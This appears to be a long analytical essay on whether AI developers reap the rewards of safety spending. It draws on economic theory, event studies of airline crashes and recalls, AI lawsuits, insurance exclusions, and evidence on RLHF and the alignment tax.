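A bank will pay more for an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes with its invoices. The developer's share of the bank's gain depends on how the two bargain. In Tsoy's model, a developer that charges a flat subscription gets a share equal to its bargaining power, which is half if the two sides are equally strong. A developer that charges by the token, the small unit of text used to meter AI use, collects less and invests less in safety. But one improvement to an AI model serves every customer. If a fix saves each of 1,000 banks $10,000 and the developer collects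 half, it earns $5 million. This is a strong reason to expect large developers to spend heavily on reliability.

Even buyers may find it hard to win damages from a company in court. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that providers of AI legal services frequently limit their liability by contract, and that many of their users turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer. A tenant who loses her home because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline probably can't afford to sue its maker. She can stop using the chatbot, but the company may lose no revenue, since she may never need it again.

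A company can lose sales by preventing harm to people who aren't its customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. A customer who makes such images would probably prefer a product without a safeguard against them.

### When buyers can judge safety

A buyer who would pay for safety still has to recognise it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, used cars vary in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. The same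 happens at every other price, so no cars sell.

Buyers who can't tell sellers apart pay for average quality, so a seller that improves its quality shares the reward with its rivals. Suppose five AI developers of equal size sell to businesses that can't tell whose model is safest. One developer makes its model safer, which is worth $10 to each of its customers. That raises the average value by $2, so every buyer will pay $2 more, whichever developer it buys from. The developer that made the improvement collects a fifth of the value it created, and its four rivals collect the rest without making their own models safer.

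How serious this is depends on how soon buyers find out what they bought. Economists distinguish goods that people can judge by looking, such as clothes, from those they can judge by using, such as wine. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses in which economists now use the term. In one, buyers don't know what they need, like a driver whose mechanic recommends a new engine. A company that asks a consultant how closely to monitor its AI agents is in this position. In the other, buyers know what they want but can't see whether they got it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. A promise that a model won't help anyone build a weapon is similar, because an ordinary customer never asks it for that help.

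AI safety is partly a credence good even when failures harm the customer, because serious failures can be rare. Suppose businesses each use an AI agent 1,000 times a year. One agent fails badly once in 1,000 uses on average, and another once in 10,000. After a year, 37% of businesses with the riskier agent have seen no failure, compared with 90% of those with the safer one, so a single business learns only a little from experience about which agent it has. If both agents were 100 times safer, about 99% or more of each group would have seen no failure, and businesses would learn almost nothing from experience.

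Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several remedies in an experiment with 936 people who played buyers and sellers of a credence good of the first kind. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied quality that was too low. Liability had a large effect, while letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had little. This suggests that competition alone may not reward safe AI. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of liability and understates that of reputation. Liability in the experiment meant that sellers had to supply sufficient quality, whereas real companies pay only if a victim sues and wins. Buyers also knew only how a seller had treated them, but real buyers can read about other people's experiences.

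Trusted public tests, like the crash tests in Daniela Amodei's comparison, would help, but they have the same problem as safety. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a private company that makes benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) captures only a fraction of what a valid benchmark is worth to society, so it invests too little in keeping it valid. This matters because models outgrow old tests, and somebody has to keep paying for new ones.

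### When the seller has future profits to lose

Many companies behave well because they want their customers to return. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this is enough. They assumed that no courts enforced promises about quality, and that a customer who received a bad product told every other customer for free. Even then, sellers cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good quality, because they lose no profit when customers leave. Sellers keep their promises only if honest sales earn a premium and all the future premiums are worth more than the gain from cheating once.

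Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping its safety tests, but its reputation for safety brings in an extra $10 million of profit a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that profit is worth $200 million if it lasts forever, so the developer runs the tests. If the developer expects its product to matter for only three years, the profit is worth about $27 million, so it skips the tests. A company that expects the whole market to change within a few years therefore has less reason to protect its reputation.

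The result also depends on customers finding out that tests were skipped, and skipped tests usually cause no visible failure. If customers find out only 5% of the time, the developer expects to lose 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, and it skips the tests even though it expects to be in business forever. Running the tests would be more profitable only if the premium were more than $50 million a year. Reputation therefore deters frequent, visible faults much better than rare ones, which are often the worst.

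This theory still supports the middle version of the win-win claim fairly well, at least for reliability. A developer with high profit margins and customers who renew every year has a lot to lose if its product proves unreliable. Klein and Leffler add that money sunk into things a company can't resell helps to keep it honest. A trusted name is a stronger guarantee than a data centre, because the company can rent out a data centre but its name is worth little to anyone else.

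### When the marginal buyer resembles the average one

A company's choice of quality also depends more on some customers than on others. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1975 that a monopolist can choose the wrong quality even when buyers judge quality perfectly. The seller's price depends on the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy. If the seller improves the product and raises the price by more than the improvement is worth to that buyer, it loses the sale. The price therefore doesn't reflect how much the improvement is worth to everyone else.

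For example, a developer sells an AI assistant to nine hospitals and a small marketing firm for $2,000 each. An extra safety check would be worth $100 to each hospital and $10 to the marketing firm, or $910 in all. But the marketing firm is close to cancelling, so the developer can raise its price by only $10 without losing the firm's $2,000. Across ten customers, that increase would bring in $100. If the check costs $300, the developer won't add it, even though it would be worth about three times that to the customers.

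The error can also go the other way. *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?* (Lambertini, 1998) explains that, for a given level of output, a monopolist supplies too little quality if the average buyer values an improvement more than the marginal buyer does, and too much if the marginal buyer values it more. If software firms will buy a coding model whatever its safety record, while cautious banks are still deciding, the developer has reason to satisfy the banks, and the software firms get more safety than they would have paid for. Anthropic's account of its business customers is plausible if the marginal buyer values safety more than the average one. Leading AI developers aren't monopolists, but each has enough control over its prices for the effect to matter.

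The developer could instead sell the hospitals a safer version at a higher price. This helps the hospitals, but it gives the developer a reason to make the cheap version worse so that hospitals don't choose it. Lambertini describes earlier models in which the seller offers the right quality in its top version and too low a quality in all the others. In his own model, this happens when the seller serves the whole market. When it serves only part of the market, each version has the right quality, but fewer people get the better ones. Either way, people who use free or cheap AI products may get less safety than they should.

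To set the right safety standard, a government needs to know what safety is worth to the average buyer, but the market price doesn't show this.

### When victims can trace the harm

A company's incentive to protect strangers has to come mostly from the law. Before victims can sue, they must find out whose product did the damage. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster usually has no idea which model wrote the emails, or whether a model wrote them at all. If victims can trace only one case in ten, a company's captured share from lawsuits is only 0.1, even if it pays in full for every traced case. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

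Even when harm can be traced to a model, its developer may not be liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). The developer might argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. To succeed, it would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly also that the model's safeguards were good enough. That last requirement would reward developers for building safeguards. But under the English *Bolam* case, professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. If the whole industry tests too little, this rule could protect a company that does the same.

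The choice of legal rule also affects how much a company spends on safety. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell showed that negligence can give companies that can't pay for all the harm they might do a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care frees them from liability.

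Suppose a company facing the same $1,000 million failure has only $400 million to lose. Under strict liability, it spends $13.9 million on safety and expects to lose another $10 million, for a total of $23.9 million. If the court instead holds companies liable only if they spend less than $23.0 million on safety, complying is cheaper. A company with only $200 million to lose would still spend less than the court requires, because that would cost it $16.9 million in all, including expected losses.

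But the court must know how much care the company should have taken and be able to see whether it did. For frontier AI, researchers still disagree about which precautions work, and companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk.

### When the company can pay

A company is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it can pay, which limits the share of the harm it bears. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of harm can bear at most a tenth of it, even if every victim sues and wins.

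In a version of the earlier example with spending in billions of dollars, the risk again starts at 10% and every $6.9 billion spent halves it. Because a tenth of this harm is still $1 trillion, the company spends $23 billion, which cuts the risk to 1%. Society would want it to spend $46 billion, which would cut the risk to 0.1%. The additional $23 billion would prevent $90 billion of expected harm but save the company only $9 billion. If the possible harm were $100 trillion, society would want $69 billion of spending, but the company would still spend $23 billion.

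Smaller companies reach this limit with much smaller harms. AI legal services often come from young companies with little money, and compensating a few ruined clients could take all of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability.

Insurance could help, but companies whose assets fall furthest short of the harm they could cause have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if someone with only $30,000 to lose buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise bear. This is why economists discuss making insurance compulsory. If premiums rose with the risk, a company would pay every year for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay itself.

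Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can see how careful a company is, and weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. An insurer can easily check whether a developer has installed a misuse filter, but not how hard the developer's researchers looked for hidden faults, which may matter more for the worst risks. A requirement to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital can also shut out small companies whose products would do more good than harm.

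Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance for the developers of the most advanced models, following the example of nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, whether or not it had been careless. This would settle who pays without anyone having to prove negligence. Other people would still bear any harm above the limit, and Trout doesn't consider the scheme a substitute for regulation.

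### The conditions and the four kinds of safety

Economic theory suggests that a company captures the largest share of the benefits from spending on ordinary reliability and the smallest share from spending on preventing catastrophe, where almost none of the conditions for capturing the benefits hold. This ranking is rough, and nobody has measured the share for each kind of AI safety.

| Condition | Reliability | Protecting users from harm to themselves | Preventing misuse | Preventing catastrophe |
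| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim is the buyer | Usually | Yes if the user pays, less so if advertisers do | Seldom, and the buyer may be the criminal | Only as one victim among very many |
| Buyers can judge safety | Yes for common errors, poorly for rare ones | Poorly, since users may like what harms them | Hardly, since honest customers never test the safeguards | No |
| The seller has future profits to lose | Yes, if customers renew and faults become known | Partly, since attached users may stay | Partly, through scandals that worry other customers | Yes, but only up to the value of the company |
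| The marginal buyer values safety as the average one does | Often, and more so if cautious businesses are the undecided ones | Doubtful, since heavy and cautious users want different things | Matters little, since most of the benefit goes to people who aren't buyers | Matters little, for the same reason |
| Victims can trace the harm | Usually | Sometimes, though other causes are hard to rule out | Seldom | Uncertain, and perhaps too late to matter |
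| The company can pay | Usually, except for small start-ups | Usually, unless very many users sue | Depends on the scale of the attack | No |

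## What share prices, lawsuits and insurance show

In industries with longer records than AI, economists have tried to measure how much of the harm a company causes falls on the company itself. They have studied airlines, carmakers and companies that lost customer data, mostly by looking at share prices.

### How an event study works

A company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn. If a plane crashes and investors expect the airline to lose passengers, pay more for insurance or face stricter rules, its share price falls at once, before those losses appear in its accounts. An event study measures that fall.

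Researchers first look at ordinary days to see how closely the company's shares follow the stock market. They use this to predict how the shares would have moved without the accident, and subtract the prediction from what actually happened:

*abnormal return = actual return − (usual drift + b × market return)*

Here b measures how strongly the shares follow the market. Suppose an airline's b is 1 and its shares have no drift. If the market rises 0.5% on the day after a crash and the airline's shares fall 1%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. For an airline worth $800 million, that is a loss of $12 million.

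A single plane crash is weak evidence of how crashes affect an airline's share price, because shares also move for other reasons. If those reasons typically move the shares by 2% a day, a fall of 1.5% after one crash could easily be chance. But across 62 crashes, the typical effect of chance on the average shrinks to about 0.25% (2% divided by the square root of 62), so an average fall of 1.5% is very unlikely to be chance.

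An event study estimates what shareholders lose after insurance has paid. Calculating the captured share also requires an estimate of the harm to the victims.

### Airlines

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) and *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) are event studies of fatal airline crashes. The second separates crashes caused by pilot error from those in which the airline was not at fault. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports the results of both in 1990 dollars.

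| Study | Crashes | Average abnormal fall in share price | Average loss to shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 with passengers on board, 1962–85 | 1.3% after one day, 1.5% after two | $12 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney, pilot error | 34, 1964–87 | 1.6% after one day, 2.3% after two | $22 million to $31 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney, airline not at fault | 22, 1964–87 | About half as large, and very imprecise | Not given |

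Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish airlines only for crashes that are the airline's fault. That would support the claim that safety is good for business, because airlines could avoid the penalty by being more careful. But Rose points out that the difference between at-fault crashes and other crashes could be due to chance.

Insurance covers most of the direct cost of a crash, so the fall in the share price mainly reflects later losses. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher insurance premiums cost an airline about $10 million after a crash that was its fault, which accounts for a third to a half of the fall. Lost passengers may explain the rest. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no drop in demand after crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the US government still regulated competition between airlines. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that airlines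 lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. This result is barely statistically significant. It also implies that an airline lost over $100 million in revenue, far more than its shareholders lost, and Rose could not reconcile the two figures.

Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that shareholders' losses were quite small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. As a rough illustration, if a crash kills 50 people and each life is valued at $2 million, the harm is $100 million, and a shareholders' loss of $12 million is 12% of that. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give a lower average loss from the same research, $4.5 million, which would be less than 5% of the harm.

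Families receive more than this, because the airline's insurer pays them. But these payments make an airline more careful only if its premiums depend on its own record. Moses and Savage say that premiums usually depended on the whole industry's record, so careful airlines helped pay for careless ones. Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's liability premiums rose after a crash that was its fault, but over five years the increases added up to only about 90% of one year's premium.

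Rose gives a good reason not to read too much into these small losses. No airline is perfectly safe, so a single crash may teach passengers little about which airlines are careless and give them little reason to leave. A small reaction could mean that passengers don't notice carelessness. It could also mean that they would punish it so severely that no airline dares to be careless, and the crashes that still happen are bad luck. Event studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

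Some evidence suggests that financial pressure can make airlines less safe. In a study of 35 US airlines, Rose found that a rise of five percentage points in an airline's profit margin was associated with over 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. The effect was probably strongest in small and mid-sized airlines. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* explains one reason why, which is a form of the judgment-proof problem. An airline close to bankruptcy saves money now by spending less on prevention, and bankruptcy protects it from the cost of a crash later.

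### When the customer is an expert

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which know far more about planes than passengers do. Businesses that buy AI models are somewhat like airlines, so aircraft makers' record may be more relevant to AI developers than airlines' record.

In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and 273 people died. Shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of their value, or $100 million, in four days. They fell another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. In 1989, another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, and early reports pointed to the design of its hydraulic system. This time the manufacturer's shares moved almost exactly with the market.

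In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987), Chalk found that manufacturers lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, so market forces must have played a part. But Rose notes that he found no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed, and that the 1979 crash probably inflated the average. She also suspects that investors in 1979 were reacting less to the manufacturer's reputation than to the possibility that the FAA would force expensive design changes.

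If share prices fall because investors expect a regulator to act, the fall is evidence that regulation raises the captured share. It doesn't support the strong version of the win-win claim, that companies don't need regulating.

In the first two weeks after the Sioux City crash, about a third of passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided one. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but thought these came from short-term trading and gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

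### Recalls and data breaches

The most optimistic evidence comes from product recalls. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that when companies recalled cars or drugs, shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the products. By one later reading, the companies lost about twelve times that cost. The obvious explanation is that customers stop trusting a company that sells faulty goods.

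But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. Evidence from later cases is also mixed. Mattel recalled several Chinese-made toys in 2007 amid heavy press coverage, but the economic consultancy NERA estimated that the effect on the toymaker's market value was negligible.

Even if the large estimate is right, losses that large may not make products safer. When investors punish disclosure more than harm, companies will disclose less. A company often decides for itself whether to announce a recall, and may do so before the fault has hurt many people. If the announcement costs it twelve times as much as the repairs, it has a strong reason to keep quiet. The same applies to an AI company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model.

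Data breaches are a closer comparison for AI, because the damage can be widespread and hard to trace. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang studied companies that had exposed people's personal information. Their share prices fell significantly on the day of the announcement and a little more the next day, but the effect then shrank and lost statistical significance. The victims were often customers, who may have stayed because people whose identities are stolen seldom know which company leaked their data, and changing banks or hospitals is a lot of trouble.

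So companies in these industries usually lose something, but their losses are often brief and small compared with the harm, even though most of the victims were customers. Strangers, such as the people under flight paths whom Moses and Savage mention, have less influence over a company's sales.

### When one company's accident hurts them all

An accident can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Savage cites research which found that in Taiwan, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months, while its rivals temporarily lost 5%. Some passengers switched airlines, but others stopped flying. In the United States, the effect on rivals was less clear, and the largest crashes may have brought them slightly more passengers for a month.

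When companies share a reputation, each has less incentive to be careful. Suppose an accident costs an industry $100 million in lost sales, spread equally over ten companies. The company responsible loses only $10 million. But the other nine lose $90 million between them, so they have good reason to make it take more care.

American nuclear power companies acted on that reason in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The institute inspects and grades plants and shows the grades to the heads of the other companies, so a badly run plant embarrasses its chief executive in front of them. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

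But peer pressure alone was not always enough. For years the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The company replaced its top managers only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987, having found that operators had slept on duty. Most nuclear companies sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Some AI developers also release models that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

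Shared reputation also affects what companies say in public. Savage notes that airlines seldom publicly compare their safety records with their rivals'. Economic theory predicts that some airlines would offer extra safety at a higher price to set themselves apart and avoid a price war. But passengers can't tell which mainstream airline is safest, so they won't pay more for safety. Airlines also consider advertising safety unseemly and fear it would remind people that planes crash. At most they hint at it, for example by praising their mechanics' experience.

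Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, thinks that by associating itself with safety, Anthropic implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines in the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights or large bodies of water in advertisements.

The comparison with airlines may partly hold for consumers, but carmakers do advertise safety, even though car crashes are at least as unpleasant to think about. One difference is that cars have crash tests and the big airlines have no equivalent. Until buyers trust a public test of AI safety, a company that talks about safety may frighten customers away from AI without persuading them that its own models are safer.

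### What AI companies have paid so far

Share prices offer little evidence about AI harm so far. Anthropic's shares had no public market before its offering, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public. Listed developers such as Alphabet are so large that most harms would have no detectable effect on their share prices. A loss of $1 billion would lower the share price of a company worth $3 trillion by about 0.03%.

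The best-known share price fall came in February 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot, Bard, making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. The fall is therefore evidence that investors care about capability and reliability, but hardly any evidence that they care about harm to people.

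Lawsuits are more informative. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones. They didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders can't compare the payments with the harm.

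In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, still lists the case among the suits against OpenAI.

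In these cases, unlike most AI harms, the victims were users and the companies had records of the conversations. Families could therefore show which product was involved and what it had written, although they still had to argue that it caused the death. After the suits, OpenAI added parental controls and Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Politicians and regulators were also pressing both companies by then, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. But they are reasonable evidence that legal risk can make companies protect their own users, even when doing so loses them some of their most devoted ones.

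The largest payment so far had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't fully cover the settlement. Compared with the price of a copy, the captured share was far above 1. Copyright law lets owners claim a set range of damages for each work without proving what they lost, and owners can check whether their books are on the list of works covered. Victims of AI-assisted fraud seldom have either advantage.

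CSIS cites data showing that the running total of US lawsuits involving generative AI was almost eleven times as high in 2025 as in 2021. But that count includes copyright suits, and a company doesn't make its models safer by buying licences for its training data.

### How contracts limit what customers recover

An AI developer's contract with its customers usually protects the developer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms.

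Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent makes a mistake that costs the company $5 million. The company can recover at most $200,000, or 4% of its loss. It can also cancel, which costs the developer future sales. For ordinary reliability, the threat of cancellation probably matters more than the damages.

Developers make an exception for intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. So developers will accept large liabilities to customers when they need to. According to CSIS, the intellectual property promise does not cover wrongful death, discrimination, AI-driven fraud or cyberattacks, among other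 harms.

This is a problem for the middle version of the win-win claim. If businesses chose suppliers mainly on safety, one would expect a safe developer to attract them by promising to pay for its models' mistakes, as a carmaker does with a long warranty. CSIS instead finds that even large businesses often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies sell the best models. But an unlimited warranty could ruin even a careful developer, because nobody yet knows how often the models will fail or what the failures will cost.

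These limits bind only people who signed the contract, so a stranger can still sue the developer for the full amount.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could make developers and their customers pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Insurers have also funded work to reduce risk. American car insurers had to pay for accidents, so they funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which opened in 1959. Its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, and its tests have prevented some accidents.

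Many insurers are trying to avoid paying for AI-related losses at all. Most business policies date from before generative AI and cover it by default. CSIS reports that over 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. One exclusion, proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer might refuse a claim merely because someone said that AI was involved. AIG, however, obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

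Insurers have two main difficulties. First, they can't see which models a customer uses or how carefully it supervises them, so they can't charge careful customers less. Second, insurance works by pooling risks that rarely cause losses at the same time, such as fires in different cities, but the best model developers supply thousands of businesses. If one flaw in a popular model causes 10,000 losses in a week, the insurer has to pay for all of them at once.

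In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed protection against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. A few specialist insurers have begun to sell it. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, which it evaluated first, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their use of AI before agreeing to cover them. Insurance is supposed to reward safety through checks like these, but the specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

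The exclusions could also increase demand for reliable models while reducing demand for AI overall. A bank that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes has more reason to choose a reliable agent than a bank whose insurer would pay. But the exclusions won't help third parties much. If a small business causes harm that it hasn't insured against and can't pay for, the victims may get nothing.

CSIS argues that better standards for managing AI would bring insurers back and speed up adoption. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told a Senate subcommittee that growth and adoption are stronger and faster where governance is robust. This is another version of the win-win claim, and Aon earns money when companies buy insurance. The claim is still quite plausible for the mistakes businesses fear most, since insurers want to sell policies and could do so if they could measure the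 risk. But insurance might not reward the prevention of much larger harms.

### The worst harms are above every limit

An insurer sets its premium according to the harm it might have to pay for. Suppose a developer buys a policy that pays up to $50 million. Each year the developer has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $50 million of harm and a separate 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that does $50 billion. The insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year for accidents and $50,000 for disasters, so a fair premium would be about $550,000. The expected harm to society is $50.5 million a year. A safeguard that made the disaster impossible would save society $50 million a year but reduce the premium by only $50,000.

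CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Some developers have considered captives, which are insurance companies they own themselves. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the developer still bears the loss.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover it (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise. Anthropic also said that its current policies "may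 not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the passage isn't a forecast. But it fits what insurers have done, and a company about to sell shares has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, except where that harm would also affect the company.

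An AI company could end up paying for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. In Dean Ball's example, an attack does $5 trillion of damage and the company is worth $800 billion, so it could pay for at most 16% of the damage, even if every victim won in court. An insurance policy like OpenAI's would cover another 0.006%.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the one that has supported American nuclear power since 1957. Private insurers would pay the first losses and the government would help with those they can't absorb. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but the captured share would rise only if the government charged developers for the cover and charged the riskier ones more. To do that, the government would need to judge the risk of a catastrophe better than insurers can today.

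## What experiments and surveys of users and buyers show

Experiments can show how people choose between a safer and a less safe product before anything has gone wrong, while share prices and lawsuits show what a company loses afterward.

### How an alignment method improved the product

The best experimental evidence that safety can be good for business comes from a study that OpenAI published in 2022. Its language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but it had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model at this stage continues text and doesn't follow instructions. If someone asks it for five career ideas, it may reply with more questions about careers, because questions on the web often come in lists. Such a model also reproduces the web's misinformation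 and abuse.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed this with RLHF, in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. Next, contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the second model scored its answers, and training pushed GPT-3 towards higher scores. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

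Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received worked examples with each prompt. There were only 40 contractors, but others who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

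This alignment method also improved the product, because GPT-3's most obvious fault was that it didn't do what people asked. Customers will pay to have that fixed, and a model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 is also much cheaper to run.

The safety gains were uneven. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but a user who wants abusive text won't ask for that. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Other people whom the model might harm did not take part in the rankings.

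### What alignment costs in performance

The same study also found that after the training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed much of this loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training, and the contractors liked the model just as much.

Later measurements vary widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small models at different strengths of alignment, with these scores out of 100:

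| Model and test | Alignment at zero | Alignment turned up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 54.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school maths | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, truthfulness | 56.4 | 61.1 |

Llama and Qwen both became more truthful. This had almost no downside for Llama, but Qwen's share of wrong answers in maths nearly doubled, from 17.8% to 34.5%, which few customers who need maths would accept.

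The tax has worried researchers more since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues safety-trained one such model on two different sets of examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Newer methods reduce the loss, but the survey reports that a slight one remains. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one of these methods, which freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and lets safety training change only the others. Training a model to reason can also make it much less safe, so a developer that sells better reasoning may have to repeat safety work it had already paid for.

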